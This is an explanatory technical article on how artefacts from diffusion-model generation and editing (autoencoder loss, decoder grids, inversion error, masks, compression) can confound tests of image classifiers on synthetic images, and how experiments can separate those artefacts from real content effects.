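# Generation artefacts as a confound when image classifiers are tested on synthetic images

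## What a failure on a generated test image can mean

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Researchers increasingly test classifiers on pictures that a diffusion model, the kind of generator behind Stable Diffusion, has produced or altered. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) used a diffusion model to change the weather in a photograph of a dog sled to mist, and ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, could no longer recognise the sled. Prabhu and colleagues treat this as an observation about one image, which would need checking across the class before anyone concluded that ResNet-50 has a systematic problem with dog sleds in bad weather. Even a failure that recurs across many edited pictures has four possible causes, and only one of them is the weakness that the tester was looking for.

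### Four causes

A failure can mean that the classifier has a semantic weakness, so that it tends to fail on a kind of content and would also fail on real photographs of that content. Prabhu and colleagues discuss a sled picture in which schnauzers replaced the huskies and ResNet-50 no longer predicted the correct class. They suggest that this may be because few training photographs show schnauzers pulling sleds.

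The generator may also have changed something that nobody asked it to change, and this unintended change can affect accuracy far more than the requested one. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass" and found that a classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, got only 2% of the results right. Plates in ImageNet usually hold food, but nearly all the plates that Stable Diffusion drew were empty. They then generated plates from a code learned from ImageNet's own plate pictures, which kept the food in place. Moving these plates to the grass lowered accuracy from 90% to 75%, while emptying them lowered it to 6%. The classifier did have a serious weakness for empty plates, but a tester who relied on the 2% result alone would have attributed the failure to the grass.

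Generation artefacts can hide a classifier's weakness as well as imitate one. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) edited chest X-rays to test a detector of collapsed lungs. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so the two appear together in the data, and the detector had in effect learned to look for the drain. A fair test removes the collapse and leaves the drain. A generator that has learned the same association may remove both, and the detector then correctly reports no collapse and passes despite its reliance on the drain.

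Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, measured this misattribution with a toy generator of coloured shapes. Sarkar deliberately introduced a fault that made the drawing style setting also change the object's size, by +30% for "rough" and −21% for "sketchy". To measure how strongly a classifier's error depended on each setting, Sarkar used the F statistic, which divides the variation in error between the levels of a setting by the variation within them. Under the faulty generator, the F value rose from 2.4 to 7.1 for style and fell from 11.4 to 3.6 for size, so the analysis had wrongly attributed sensitivity to size to style. Sarkar could see the shift by comparing these results with those from a faultless version of the generator, but nobody has a faultless generator for photographs.

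Sometimes a classifier is marked wrong because the generated image no longer matches its label. *LANCE* edits an image by editing its caption, and discards any edit whose wording is too close to the class name. This filter misses edits that remove the labelled object indirectly, such as turning the typewriter into a stapler in an image labelled "space bar". For handwritten digits, *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) distinguishes generated images that keep their label, valid images that no longer match it, and images that are not valid inputs. It adds that existing test generators often assume the label still applies.

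Fifteen people rated a sample of 50 *LANCE* images and found the original label still plausible for 95%. Prabhu and colleagues concede that bad edits can confound a measured drop in accuracy but think them too rare to do much harm. But ResNet-50's accuracy fell only 5.8 points on the edited set, from about 80%. If one image in twenty has a wrong label, and ResNet-50 would otherwise have classified four in five of those correctly, wrong labels could account for about four of the 5.8 points. The true share could be well below that, or above it, because a sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate of the error rate.

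The remaining possible cause is a generation artefact, a property of an image that comes from the generating or editing process and not from the scene it shows. Examples are an altered fine texture, a peak in the frequency spectrum, or a seam where an edited region meets the rest. Pérez-García and colleagues often saw such seams when an editor worked only inside a marked region. Other traces are invisible to people but easy for a neural network to detect. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) used generators to recreate 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears from written descriptions, and a network trained to separate the real pictures from the generated ones did so very easily, even with current generators. Generated pictures therefore contain cues that a classifier could use, but this does not establish that artefacts cause failures. A picture recreated from a description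 also differs in composition, so the network may have used more than artefacts, and a classifier trained to name animals need not rely on the same cues.

### How a diffusion model makes and edits a picture

A diffusion model learns by undoing damage. During training, software adds random noise to a photograph $x_0$ in many small steps, so that after $t$ steps the picture is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

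Here $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the photograph is left and shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. A neural network receives $x_t$ and learns to estimate $\epsilon$. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, estimates the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats until a clean image remains. Because the starting noise contains no scene, the scene comes from what the network learned in training.

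Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, so it works on a compressed version of an image instead of on pixels. An autoencoder's encoder turns a picture into a smaller array of numbers, called the latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into a picture. Compression loses some detail that the decoder must fill in, so even a faithful reconstruction of a real photograph may contain traces of the decoder. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) attributes some low-level traces to this decoding step.

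Text enters at every step of the denoising. The network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt ($\epsilon_c$) and once with an empty prompt ($\epsilon_\varnothing$), and the model then exaggerates the difference:

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + w\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

A larger weight $w$ makes the image match the prompt more closely. Prabhu and colleagues used 7.5. Pérez-García and colleagues used 15, but only inside the region they wanted to change, so that the disease would disappear completely and the rest of the X-ray would stay roughly the same.

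The generator made the plates in the grass from text alone, with no original image, so it determined everything in the picture, including the crockery, the light and the camera angle. That leaves a lot of room for unintended changes in content. The misty dog sled began as a real photograph. Editing a photograph requires inversion, which means finding the noise and settings from which the model will reproduce it. DDIM, a deterministic way of running the model, makes this possible. It adds no fresh noise along the way, so each starting noise leads to exactly one picture, and software can run the process backwards from the photograph to its noise. The model then runs forwards from the same noise with an altered caption.

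The copy is imperfect, and strong text guidance makes it less accurate. Prabhu and colleagues corrected for this by adjusting the numbers that represent the empty prompt at each step until the path back to the picture matched the path away from it. For a share of the steps, they also copied the model's attention maps, which record how parts of the picture relate to each other and to the words, from the original to the edited version. A large change, such as new weather or a new background, works only if the maps are copied for a small share of the steps, so background edits preserve less of the original than a change of adjective does.

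*ImageNet-E* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) edited animal photographs without inversion. It partly noised each photograph, then denoised it while steering the background towards more or less visual complexity, using a mask to restore the original animal at every step. Editing with or without inversion keeps more of the source image than generation from scratch, which is why Pérez-García and colleagues prefer editing for testing.

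### Splitting the drop in accuracy

Editing also lets the tester run the whole procedure and request nothing. Such a run is a null edit. The simplest kind is a reconstruction control, in which the original test images go through inversion and regeneration unchanged and then to the classifier. Write $A_{\text{real}}$ for the classifier's accuracy on the original photographs, $A_{\text{null}}$ for its accuracy after the null edit and $A_{\text{edit}}$ for its accuracy after the real one. Then

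$$A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{edit}} = (A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{null}}) + (A_{\text{null}} - A_{\text{edit}})$$

Li and colleagues found that ResNet-50 scored 92.69% on the original animal pictures. Its score fell by 1.97 points when they noised and denoised the pictures without steering, and by 13.35 points when they steered the background towards complexity. This suggests that the process itself accounted for 1.97 points of the larger drop and the new background for the other 11.38. Null edits, which run the process without asking for a change, often appear to have this little effect. In *PRISM* (2025), for example, inverted medical images barely changed a classifier's outputs.

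The equation is true by definition. Reading $A_{\text{null}} - A_{\text{edit}}$ as the effect of content takes two assumptions, and neither comes for free.

One assumption is that the null edit carries as much artefact as the real edit. The example above gives reason to doubt this. Li and colleagues define complexity as the summed amplitude of the image's frequency spectrum and steer the background by increasing that sum, so only the steered images have deliberately altered frequencies. Some of the 11.38 points may therefore come from unnatural texture that the null edit lacks. *LANCE* raises a similar concern, because a background edit uses an altered caption that pulls the image away from the original, while a reconstruction does not.

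The other assumption is that artefact and content do not interact. Suppose the tester could photograph the edited scenes for real, and call the accuracy on those photographs $A_{\text{new}}$. The quantity of interest is $A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{new}}$, the cost of the new content with no generator involved. It equals $A_{\text{null}} - A_{\text{edit}}$ only if

$$A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{null}} = A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{edit}}$$

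The decomposition is correct only if the artefact lowers accuracy as much on the new content as on the old. In an invented example, a classifier scores 90% on the originals, 88% after the null edit and 76% after the real edit. The decomposition attributes the 12-point drop from 88% to 76% to content. But if real photographs of the new scenes would have scored 84%, content accounts for only 6 points, and the artefact lowers accuracy by 8 points on the unfamiliar scenes, compared with 2 on the familiar ones. This is plausible, because a classifier may recognise a husky team on snow so confidently that a slight disturbance of texture changes nothing, but only barely recognise the same team in mist, so that the same disturbance changes its answer. A null edit run on the original scenes cannot detect this difference. Sarkar describes the same limit in a different setting, where analysing one factor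 at a time captures each factor's average effect, but the tester may need larger designs that vary factors together when they interact strongly.

Even if both assumptions hold, $A_{\text{null}} - A_{\text{edit}}$ combines the effects of the requested change, any unrequested changes to the scene, and any labels that the edit made false. It separates these three causes from artefacts, but not from each other.

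Images generated from text have no original to reconstruct, so Vendrow and colleagues adapted the idea. They measured the drop in accuracy between images generated from a plain prompt and images generated from that prompt with the new setting added, so that both sets would contain the generator's artefacts. This comparison relies on the same assumptions as the reconstruction method.

### Why a tester needs to know

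A semantic weakness predicts failures in use. Real dog sleds travel through mist, so if mist makes the classifier fail, adding misty pictures to its training data is a sensible remedy. Li and colleagues tried a similar repair after finding that ResNet-50 was sensitive to backgrounds. They swapped backgrounds at random during training, and accuracy on ImageNet's real validation photographs rose from 77.48% to 79.00%, although only 8,781 training images had the masks needed for the swap. They call this a toy example, and varied backgrounds might have helped any classifier, whether or not it had been found sensitive to them.

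A failure caused by generation artefacts may predict nothing about real photographs, and attempts to fix it can be misdirected. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) argues that a network retrained on unrealistic images learns their unrealistic features and improves little or not at all on a real-world test set. This matters more when the reported failure is large. On *ImageNet-D* (2024), a test set of diffusion-generated objects, every model examined lost more than 16% in accuracy against ImageNet, and ordinary vision models lost close to 50 or 60%. Accuracy alone cannot show whether such a loss predicts widespread trouble with unusual scenes or largely reflects the unfamiliar texture of the generated images.

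Some classifiers have to work on generated images, so for them sensitivity to artefacts is a real fault. Online platforms use safety classifiers to find violent or sexual images, for example, and image generators use them to screen their output. In *UnsafeBench* (2024), Qu, Shen and colleagues labelled some 10,000 real and generated images as safe or unsafe and found that classifiers trained only on real images, such as NudeNet, did worse on the generated ones. They attribute this to artistic styles and grid layouts as well as image quality, so fine texture is at most part of the explanation, but an operator has to fix the problem whatever its cause. Classifiers that were not intended for generated images may soon have to handle generated detail too. According to *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026), smartphone makers have begun to build generative models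 into digital zoom and night photography, and these models can invent detail that the lens never resolved, even the characters on a license plate.

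## Traces that image generators leave, and how they are measured

A latent diffusion model can leave traces when its autoencoder compresses and rebuilds a picture, when its network denoises, and when software inverts or masks a photograph to edit it. Image files also differ in size and compression for reasons unrelated to generation, and researchers have sometimes mistaken these differences for traces of a generator. Most measurements come from image forensics, which aims to catch fakes, so they describe artefact detectors (models or scores that estimate whether a picture bears traces of generation) rather than classifiers that name objects.

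### Detail lost in the autoencoder

Stable Diffusion's autoencoder shrinks a picture eightfold in each direction, so the latent has one position for every 64 pixels. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Overrely on Global Artifacts*, explain which details go missing. They treat a photograph as $x = s + n$, where $s$ is the scene and $n$ is the random grain that a camera sensor adds. The latent $z$ has room for the scene but very little for the grain. An autoencoder that learns to minimise squared error returns roughly the average of all the photographs that fit the latent, $E[x \mid z]$. The variance of the original splits into two parts:

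$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \mathrm{Var}(E[x \mid z]) + E[\mathrm{Var}(x \mid z)]$$

The rebuilt picture contains only the first part. Grain belongs to the second part, so the rebuilt picture is weaker at the high frequencies where grain dominates.

The argument assumes that squared error dominates the training. Modern autoencoders also train on other objectives, so Nebioglu and colleagues checked the prediction by passing photographs through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 without any diffusion. The error in the rebuilt pictures correlated with the amount of fine detail in the originals at 0.94, so a husky's fur should be rebuilt less accurately than a clear sky. In a stress test, an edit that adds a detailed background can therefore change the amount of artefact as well as the scene.

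### The decoder's grid

The decoder expands each position in the latent into a block of pixels. It applies the same operations at every position, so any unevenness in those operations repeats at the block spacing. The image's Fourier spectrum shows how strongly the image varies at each spatial frequency, and a pattern that repeats every $P$ pixels appears in it as isolated peaks at multiples of $1/P$.

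To make such peaks visible, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, first removed most of the scene. They applied a denoising filter $\mathcal{D}$ to each picture $x_i$, kept the residue $r_i = x_i - \mathcal{D}(x_i)$, and averaged the power of its Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ over 1,000 pictures:

$$S(k,l) = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000} \left|\mathcal{F}[r_i](k,l)\right|^2$$

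Averaging over many images evens out their differences and leaves what they share. Two latent diffusion models whose decoders enlarge fourfold had peaks at frequencies that are multiples of 1/4, and a third, whose decoder enlarges eightfold, had them at multiples of 1/8. *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (2022) similarly reports grid-like patterns from latent diffusion but not from ADM or PNDM, which denoise pixels directly and have no such decoder. The grid in Stable Diffusion's images was very subtle.

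In *Beyond Spectral Peaks*, Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025) show that newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux 1.1 Pro and DALL·E 3, still leave spectral peaks, usually at periods of 4, 8 or 16 pixels. They also tested whether artefact detectors depend on these peaks by setting the spectrum to zero at and around the grid frequencies. Of five neural detectors that worked well on the unaltered images, one lost about half of its detections, another lost between 11% and 26% depending on the grid removed, and the other three lost less than 10%. The same removal cut detections by between 69% and 97% for two simple scores that measure only the peaks, which suggests that it worked. Most of the neural detectors must therefore be using something else.

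One possible trace is a broad mismatch with the frequency spectrum of natural photographs, in which power falls off smoothly towards higher frequencies and concentrates along the horizontal and vertical directions. Corvi and colleagues found that generated images depart from this pattern at middle and high frequencies, and that generators reproduce diagonal detail especially poorly.

### What denoising changes

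Denoising also leaves a trace. To separate it from the autoencoder's, Cozzolino and colleagues, in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, inverted 1,000 photographs partway towards noise and then regenerated them. The further the inversion went, the more of the final picture came from the diffusion model. The copies stayed nearly identical to the originals up to about half the full depth, but the artefact detector's score passed the threshold for "synthetic" well before that. Passing real photographs through the autoencoder alone had little effect on this detector, reducing the share it accepted as real from 97.9% to 95.5%.

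The regenerated latents also varied less. Cozzolino and colleagues measured this with the effective dimensionality,

$$\mathrm{ED} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big)$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the total variance that lies along the $j$-th principal direction of the latents. If the variance spreads evenly over $D$ directions, ED equals $D$, and if a few directions dominate, it is much smaller. It fell as the inversion went deeper, reached its lowest value at about three quarters of the full depth, and never returned to the level of the photographs. This fits the common impression that diffusion models draw over-smooth textures, although the measurement concerns latents and not visible texture.

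Repeated texture is harder to attribute to denoising. Corvi and colleagues found regularly repeating patterns in generated pictures, but they traced some to the decoder's enlargement factor, and others came from the training photographs. Two diffusion models trained on JPEG-compressed bedroom pictures reproduced the compression pattern in their output.

### Inversion under strong text guidance

Editing a real photograph adds an error that generation from text does not have. At each step, DDIM uses the network's noise estimate $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ to work out what the clean picture would be, and then adds the estimated noise back at the lower level that the next step requires:

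$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

Inversion runs the same formula in the other direction, with $t+1$ in place of $t-1$. An exact reversal would need the noise estimate at $x_{t+1}$, but the software has not computed $x_{t+1}$ yet, so it uses the estimate at $x_t$. The resulting errors accumulate over the steps. Cozzolino and colleagues found that inverting a photograph all the way to noise and then regenerating it very often changed its content, even without extra text guidance. The alternative is to add random noise to the photograph, but *MDP* (2023) points out that the model is then not guaranteed to reconstruct it.

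Strong guidance amplifies these errors, as *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) notes. Software normally inverts with the guidance weight $w$ set to 1, where the noise estimate is simply $\epsilon_c$. At an editing weight of 7.5 it becomes

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_c + 6.5\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

The second term pushes the image further towards the caption. The inversion did not include this push, so generation no longer follows the path that would have led back to the photograph.

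The correction that Prabhu and colleagues used for *LANCE* is null-text inversion, which Mokady and colleagues proposed in 2023. *Enhancing Text-to-Image Editing via Hybrid Mask-Informed Fusion* (2024) sets it out as an algorithm. The software inverts the photograph at $w = 1$ and stores every intermediate state $x^*_t$. It then raises $w$ to 7.5, starts from the noisiest state, $\hat x_T = x^*_T$, and works back towards the picture. Before each step it adjusts $\varnothing_t$, the numbers that encode the empty prompt, so that the step will land close to the stored state:

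$$\varnothing_t \leftarrow \varnothing_t - \eta\,\nabla_{\varnothing}\,\big\| x^*_{t-1} - \mathrm{DDIM}(\hat x_t, \varnothing_t, c) \big\|$$

Here $c$ is the caption and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. After a fixed number of adjustments, the software takes the step and starts adjusting for the next step from the same $\varnothing_t$. Errors are less likely to build up because each step has its own target.

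*Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) shows that if each step starts close enough to the stored path, the optimisation's best replacement for the empty prompt is approximately the caption itself. Then $\epsilon_\varnothing$ equals $\epsilon_c$, the push vanishes for any $w$, and the software can skip the optimisation.

This helps explain why a reconstruction disturbs a photograph less than an edit does. Guidance has almost no effect when the caption is unchanged, but a new caption makes the two estimates differ again, and guidance then adds a push of 6.5 times that difference.

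### Masks and seams

Many editors regenerate only the region inside a mask. In a latent diffusion model this does not protect the rest of the picture, because the decoder redraws every pixel. Nebioglu and colleagues show a portrait in which the mask covered the nose and the eye changed slightly as well. They then pasted the original pixels back outside the mask. With $M$ equal to 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it, and $\tilde x$ as the edited picture, the result is

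$$x_{\text{ex}} = M \odot \tilde x + (1 - M) \odot x$$

Detection accuracy fell sharply even though all the generated content was still in the pictures. One artefact detector had separated ordinary edits from real photographs with 94.2% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 55.4%, and the share of edited pictures it caught fell from 89.0% to 11.4%. The accuracy of two commercial services fell from above 91% to about 55%. These detectors had responded mostly to the decoder's effect on the background and hardly at all to the generated content.

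Pasting the original pixels back therefore removes the autoencoder's trace from most of the picture, but it creates a border between original and redrawn pixels. If colour, light or grain differ across that border, they produce a seam like those Pérez-García and colleagues saw in edited X-rays. The remaining artefact also covers exactly the region that the tester changed, which makes the artefact and the change harder to separate.

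### Size and compression

JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and leaves a grid with the same period as the one left by a decoder that enlarges eightfold. Corvi and colleagues found with Stable Diffusion that strong compression can completely hide a generator's trace, so Mandelli and colleagues used only uncompressed images.

Compression can also create differences between real and generated images that the generator did not cause. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) showed that the real and generated images in GenImage, a large dataset for training artefact detectors, differ in JPEG compression and in size, and that detectors learn these differences. Removing the differences made detectors much more robust to compression and substantially changed how well they transferred from one generator to another. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) describes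 the typical fault, in which every real image is a JPEG file and every generated one is in a lossless format.

The detector DIRE inverts and regenerates a picture, subtracts the result from the original, and classifies the difference image. Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, found that DIRE's published data stored the difference images of real photographs as JPEG files and those of generated pictures as lossless PNG files. With these files they reproduced the near-perfect accuracy that DIRE's developers had reported. When they converted the generated pictures' difference images to JPEG at the same quality and changed nothing else, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance.

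Real and generated pictures should match in file format and compression when they are compared. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) compresses GenImage's generated pictures at a quality close to that of the real ones, and also evaluates on Synthbuster, where both real and generated pictures are in raw format. Tests of object classifiers need the same precaution. If the photographs are JPEG files and the edited versions are PNG files, part of any drop in accuracy may come from the file format. Image size can also matter, because most classifiers shrink their input to a fixed size, and shrinking removes more fine texture from a large picture than from a small one.

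### How well a network can tell

*Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that ordinary image classifiers can be trained to separate real photographs from the output of diffusion models that learned from the same photographs. The ImageNet classifiers trained on 100,000 real and 100,000 generated images. Accuracy was above 98% in nine of the thirteen tests, and the lowest was 86.4%. In a control test, where the classifiers had to separate two batches of images from the same generator, accuracy stayed between 50% and 51%.

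The trace is present throughout the image. ResNet-50 reached 99.78% accuracy using only a 16-pixel square from the centre, and 99.97% using randomly placed 64-pixel squares. Such a small central square shows very little of any object, so unusual scenes are unlikely to explain the result. Compression is a more serious possibility, because Corvi and colleagues found faint JPEG traces in ImageNet's photographs and none in the images from diffusion models trained on them. But ResNet-50 also distinguished the images of two diffusion models, U-ViT-H/2 and DiT-XL/2, with 99.66% accuracy in a comparison that included no photographs. When the two generators were the smallest and largest versions of one model, accuracy dropped to between 57% and 75%, although the larger version makes visibly better images. The trace therefore seems to depend more on how a generator is built than on how good its images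 look.

Studies disagree somewhat about where in the spectrum the trace lies. You et al. found that a classifier struggled only when they removed everything except the lowest frequencies. Cozzolino et al. built hybrids of a photograph and its regenerated copy, and found that replacing only the copy's lowest frequencies with the photograph's was enough to change the detector's decision from synthetic to real. Differences in design could explain this. You et al. trained a new classifier for each band of frequencies, so their result shows where usable information exists. Cozzolino et al. examined already trained detectors that work on pictures shrunk to 224 pixels, and the shrinking removes much of the fine texture.

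AEROBLADE, the method that Ricker and colleagues developed, needs no training. It passes a picture $x$ through an autoencoder with encoder $\mathcal{E}$ and decoder $\mathcal{D}$, and measures how far the result lies from the original:

$$\Delta(x) = d\big(x, \mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x))\big)$$

A generated picture has already come out of an autoencoder's decoder, so passing it through the autoencoder again changes it little, while a photograph loses detail. The tester may not know which generator made a picture, so the method tries several autoencoders and keeps the smallest reconstruction error. On 1,000 pictures from each of seven generators and 1,000 photographs, the mean average precision was 0.992, where 1 means that every generated picture ranks ahead of every real one. The method also worked on Midjourney, apparently because its autoencoder, which is not public, resembles Stable Diffusion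 2's.

The score depends on an image's content as well as its origin. The autoencoder reconstructs plain areas well even in photographs, so a real picture of a clear sky can have a low error. Ricker and colleagues also warn that simple generated pictures, such as logos, are harder to detect. Using such a score to clean a test set may therefore remove some kinds of scene more often than others.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting the Final Component of Generator Architectures for AI-Generated Image Detection*, passed real photographs through only the last stage of a generator, which turns an internal representation into pixels. In Stable Diffusion this stage is the decoder. In other generators it is a network that converts discrete codes into pixels, or a final round of denoising. The researchers then trained a detector to distinguish the photographs from these copies, which show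 the same scenes. With 100 training copies from each of the three kinds of final stage, the detector averaged 98.83% accuracy on 22 test sets from generators not used in training.

That transfer is good evidence that the last stage leaves much of the trace in ordinary generated pictures. In a more direct test, Liu and colleagues trained a detector only on photographs that had passed through the final component of HiDream, a recent generator, and tested it on pictures that HiDream had made from text. It scored 90.5%. Compression is unlikely to explain the wider result. The training photographs came from COCO, which consists of JPEG files, so a detector that relied only on missing compression should have flagged the uncompressed photographs in Synthbuster as generated, but the detector accepted nearly all of them as real.

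### Detectors and object classifiers

A network's response to a trace depends heavily on its training. Cozzolino and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both built detectors on DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision network. Cozzolino and colleagues left DINOv3 unchanged and trained a single layer on top of it, using pictures generated entirely by Stable Diffusion. Their detector barely responded to an autoencoder pass. Liu and colleagues retrained the whole network on photographs that had been through a generator's last stage, and their detector responded to little besides the traces of that stage. An object classifier has had neither kind of training, so a detector's accuracy does not show whether the classifier's answers change with the trace.

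The internal features of such a network may still carry the trace. You et al. took two networks that had learned from unlabelled photographs and, without changing them, trained a linear classifier on their features. It separated real from generated pictures with 65% to 92% accuracy, depending on the network and the data.

AEROBLADE's distance $d$ compares activations of VGG16, an object classifier trained on ImageNet. Average precision on Stable Diffusion 1.1 was 0.979 with activations from the second of five layers and 0.867 with those from the fifth, the layer nearest the class decision. The early layers of an object classifier thus respond to what the autoencoder changes, and the difference between real and generated pictures becomes less distinct in later layers. These figures do not show whether enough of that difference remains to change the predicted class.

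## Experiments that change the artefacts and keep the content

To find out whether a generator's trace changes an object classifier's answers, a tester can take real photographs, add the trace without altering the scene, and run the same classifier on both versions. The scene and its label stay the same, so any change in accuracy comes from the trace. Each photograph also serves as its own comparison. If $b$ of $n$ photographs go from right to wrong and $c$ go from wrong to right, accuracy drops by

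$$\frac{b-c}{n}$$

A drop in accuracy near zero can mean that few answers changed, or that many changed from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right, so the two counts are worth reporting separately.

### The autoencoder round trip

The mildest treatment is to encode and decode a photograph with the autoencoder, without denoising. Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues (2022) did this to 1,000 chest X-rays in *Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains*, using the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then ran an existing classifier, DenseNet-121, on the originals and the rebuilt copies to detect twelve medical findings.

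Chambon and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to an X-ray with the finding than to one without it. The AUC changed by 0.004 or less for nine of the twelve findings. It fell from 0.766 to 0.728 for lung lesions, from 0.811 to 0.791 for collapsed lungs and from 0.753 to 0.739 for pneumonia. Only about 30 of the X-rays showed a collapsed lung and fewer than 80 a lesion, so chance may explain part of those two drops. Accuracy for lung lesions was 91.5% both before and after. Accuracy changes only when a score crosses the decision threshold, so a tester who measured only accuracy would have missed the largest drop in AUC.

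A radiologist compared 100 of the pairs and found no potentially problematic changes in the copies' diagnostic information. But the autoencoder had scrambled almost all the small text printed on the X-rays and blurred some wires and parts of medical devices. A round trip therefore preserves the scene but not its smallest details. This could affect a collapsed-lung detector that relies on the chest drain, like the one Pérez-García and colleagues tested, because a blurred tube is a weaker cue.

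*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) includes a baseline in which NVAE, an older generator, encodes and then decodes photographs of faces. A classifier that detects eyeglasses was right on 99.43% of the decoded faces. Its accuracy on the originals cannot have exceeded 100%, so encoding and decoding lowered accuracy by at most 0.57 percentage points. Eyeglasses are easy to detect, however, and most object classifiers have to make finer distinctions.

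The loss of accuracy also depends on how strongly the autoencoder compresses. *ChannelTok* (2026) passed ImageNet's validation photographs through its own autoencoder, which can store a picture in more or fewer units, and classified the copies with DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of units. A result for one generator's autoencoder may therefore not hold for another's.

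A round trip closely imitates the trace that masked editing leaves outside the mask, but it has no equivalent of the new content that the diffusion model generates inside the mask. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) measured how much masked editing shifts the frequency spectrum of the background, which the editor was supposed to leave alone. A round trip alone reproduced 97.3% of the shift, and running the denoiser as well, with the latents frozen, added only 1.6%.

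None of these studies reports a current ImageNet classifier's accuracy on photographs before and after they are encoded and decoded by the autoencoder of a current generator such as Flux or Qwen-Image. Measuring this would take little work because it needs no prompts, new photographs or new labels.

### Noising to increasing depth

A tester can add denoising artefacts to a photograph by partly noising it and letting a diffusion model denoise it. Doing this at increasing noise levels gives a dose-response curve. At low levels the model redraws only fine texture, but at higher levels the noise hides whole parts of the scene and the model fills them with new content. A latent diffusion model passes the photograph through its autoencoder even when the tester adds no noise, so its curve starts at the autoencoder's reconstruction, whereas the curve for a model that works directly on pixels starts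 at the original photograph.

Researchers studying adversarial attacks have measured parts of this curve for other reasons. An adversarial attack changes a picture very slightly so that a classifier gives a wrong answer. Diffusion purification is a defence that adds enough noise to swamp the change, then denoises the picture and passes it to the classifier. The defence has to process every input, including harmless ones, so its developers also report clean accuracy, the classifier's accuracy on unattacked photographs after purification.

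*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, which introduced the purifier DiffPure, bounds the distance between a photograph $x$ and its purified copy $\hat x$. For a photograph that nobody has attacked, and a denoising network whose output stays within a fixed limit, the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\|\hat x - x\| \le \sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1}\;C_\delta + \gamma(t^*)\,C_s$$

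Here $t^*$ is the depth as a fraction of the full noising process, $\gamma(t^*)$ grows with the noise added up to that depth, and $C_\delta$ and $C_s$ do not depend on depth. Both terms are zero at $t^*=0$ and increase with $t^*$. The bound limits the total change, but it does not distinguish altered texture from altered objects.

On ImageNet, at a depth of 0.15, *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* reports clean accuracies of 67.79% for ResNet-50, 71.16% for a wider version of it, and 73.63% for DeiT-S, a vision transformer. It compares these figures with other defences, not with the same classifiers undefended. The ResNet-50 that Li and colleagues retrained with swapped backgrounds had an accuracy of 77.48% before retraining, which would put the loss for ResNet-50 at very roughly 10 points. The three classifiers differ in accuracy on unaltered photographs, so the figures do not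 show which is most sensitive.

*Divide and Conquer* (2025) reports that ResNet-50 with another purifier had a clean accuracy of 73.96% at a depth of 0.2, 72.85% at 0.3 and 61.71% at 0.4. The sharp fall after 0.3 suggests that the purifier had begun to remove what identifies the class. Accuracy on attacked photographs also suggests this. It rose from 40.63% at 0.2 to 48.24% at 0.3, which is consistent with more noise removing more of the attack, and then fell to 41.67% at 0.4. This purifier also kept more accuracy at 0.2 than DiffPure did at 0.15, so the loss depends on the method as well as the depth.

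A loss of a few points is hard to establish with a small sample. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) re-ran one purifier on 256 ImageNet pictures and measured a score of 69.5. The original publication had reported 74.5, but the difference was within the 95% confidence interval. Comparing each picture with its own original is more precise than comparing two separate averages.

*DiffDefense* (Silva, Seidenari and Del Bimbo, 2023) reports the accuracy of the same classifier with and without a defence. The defence is a kind of inversion that finds the starting noise by optimisation. With it, accuracy fell from 99.14% to 99.06% on handwritten digits and from 95.18% to 94.38% on handwritten Japanese characters. Handwriting has little texture for a generator to disturb, so accuracy may well fall more on photographs.

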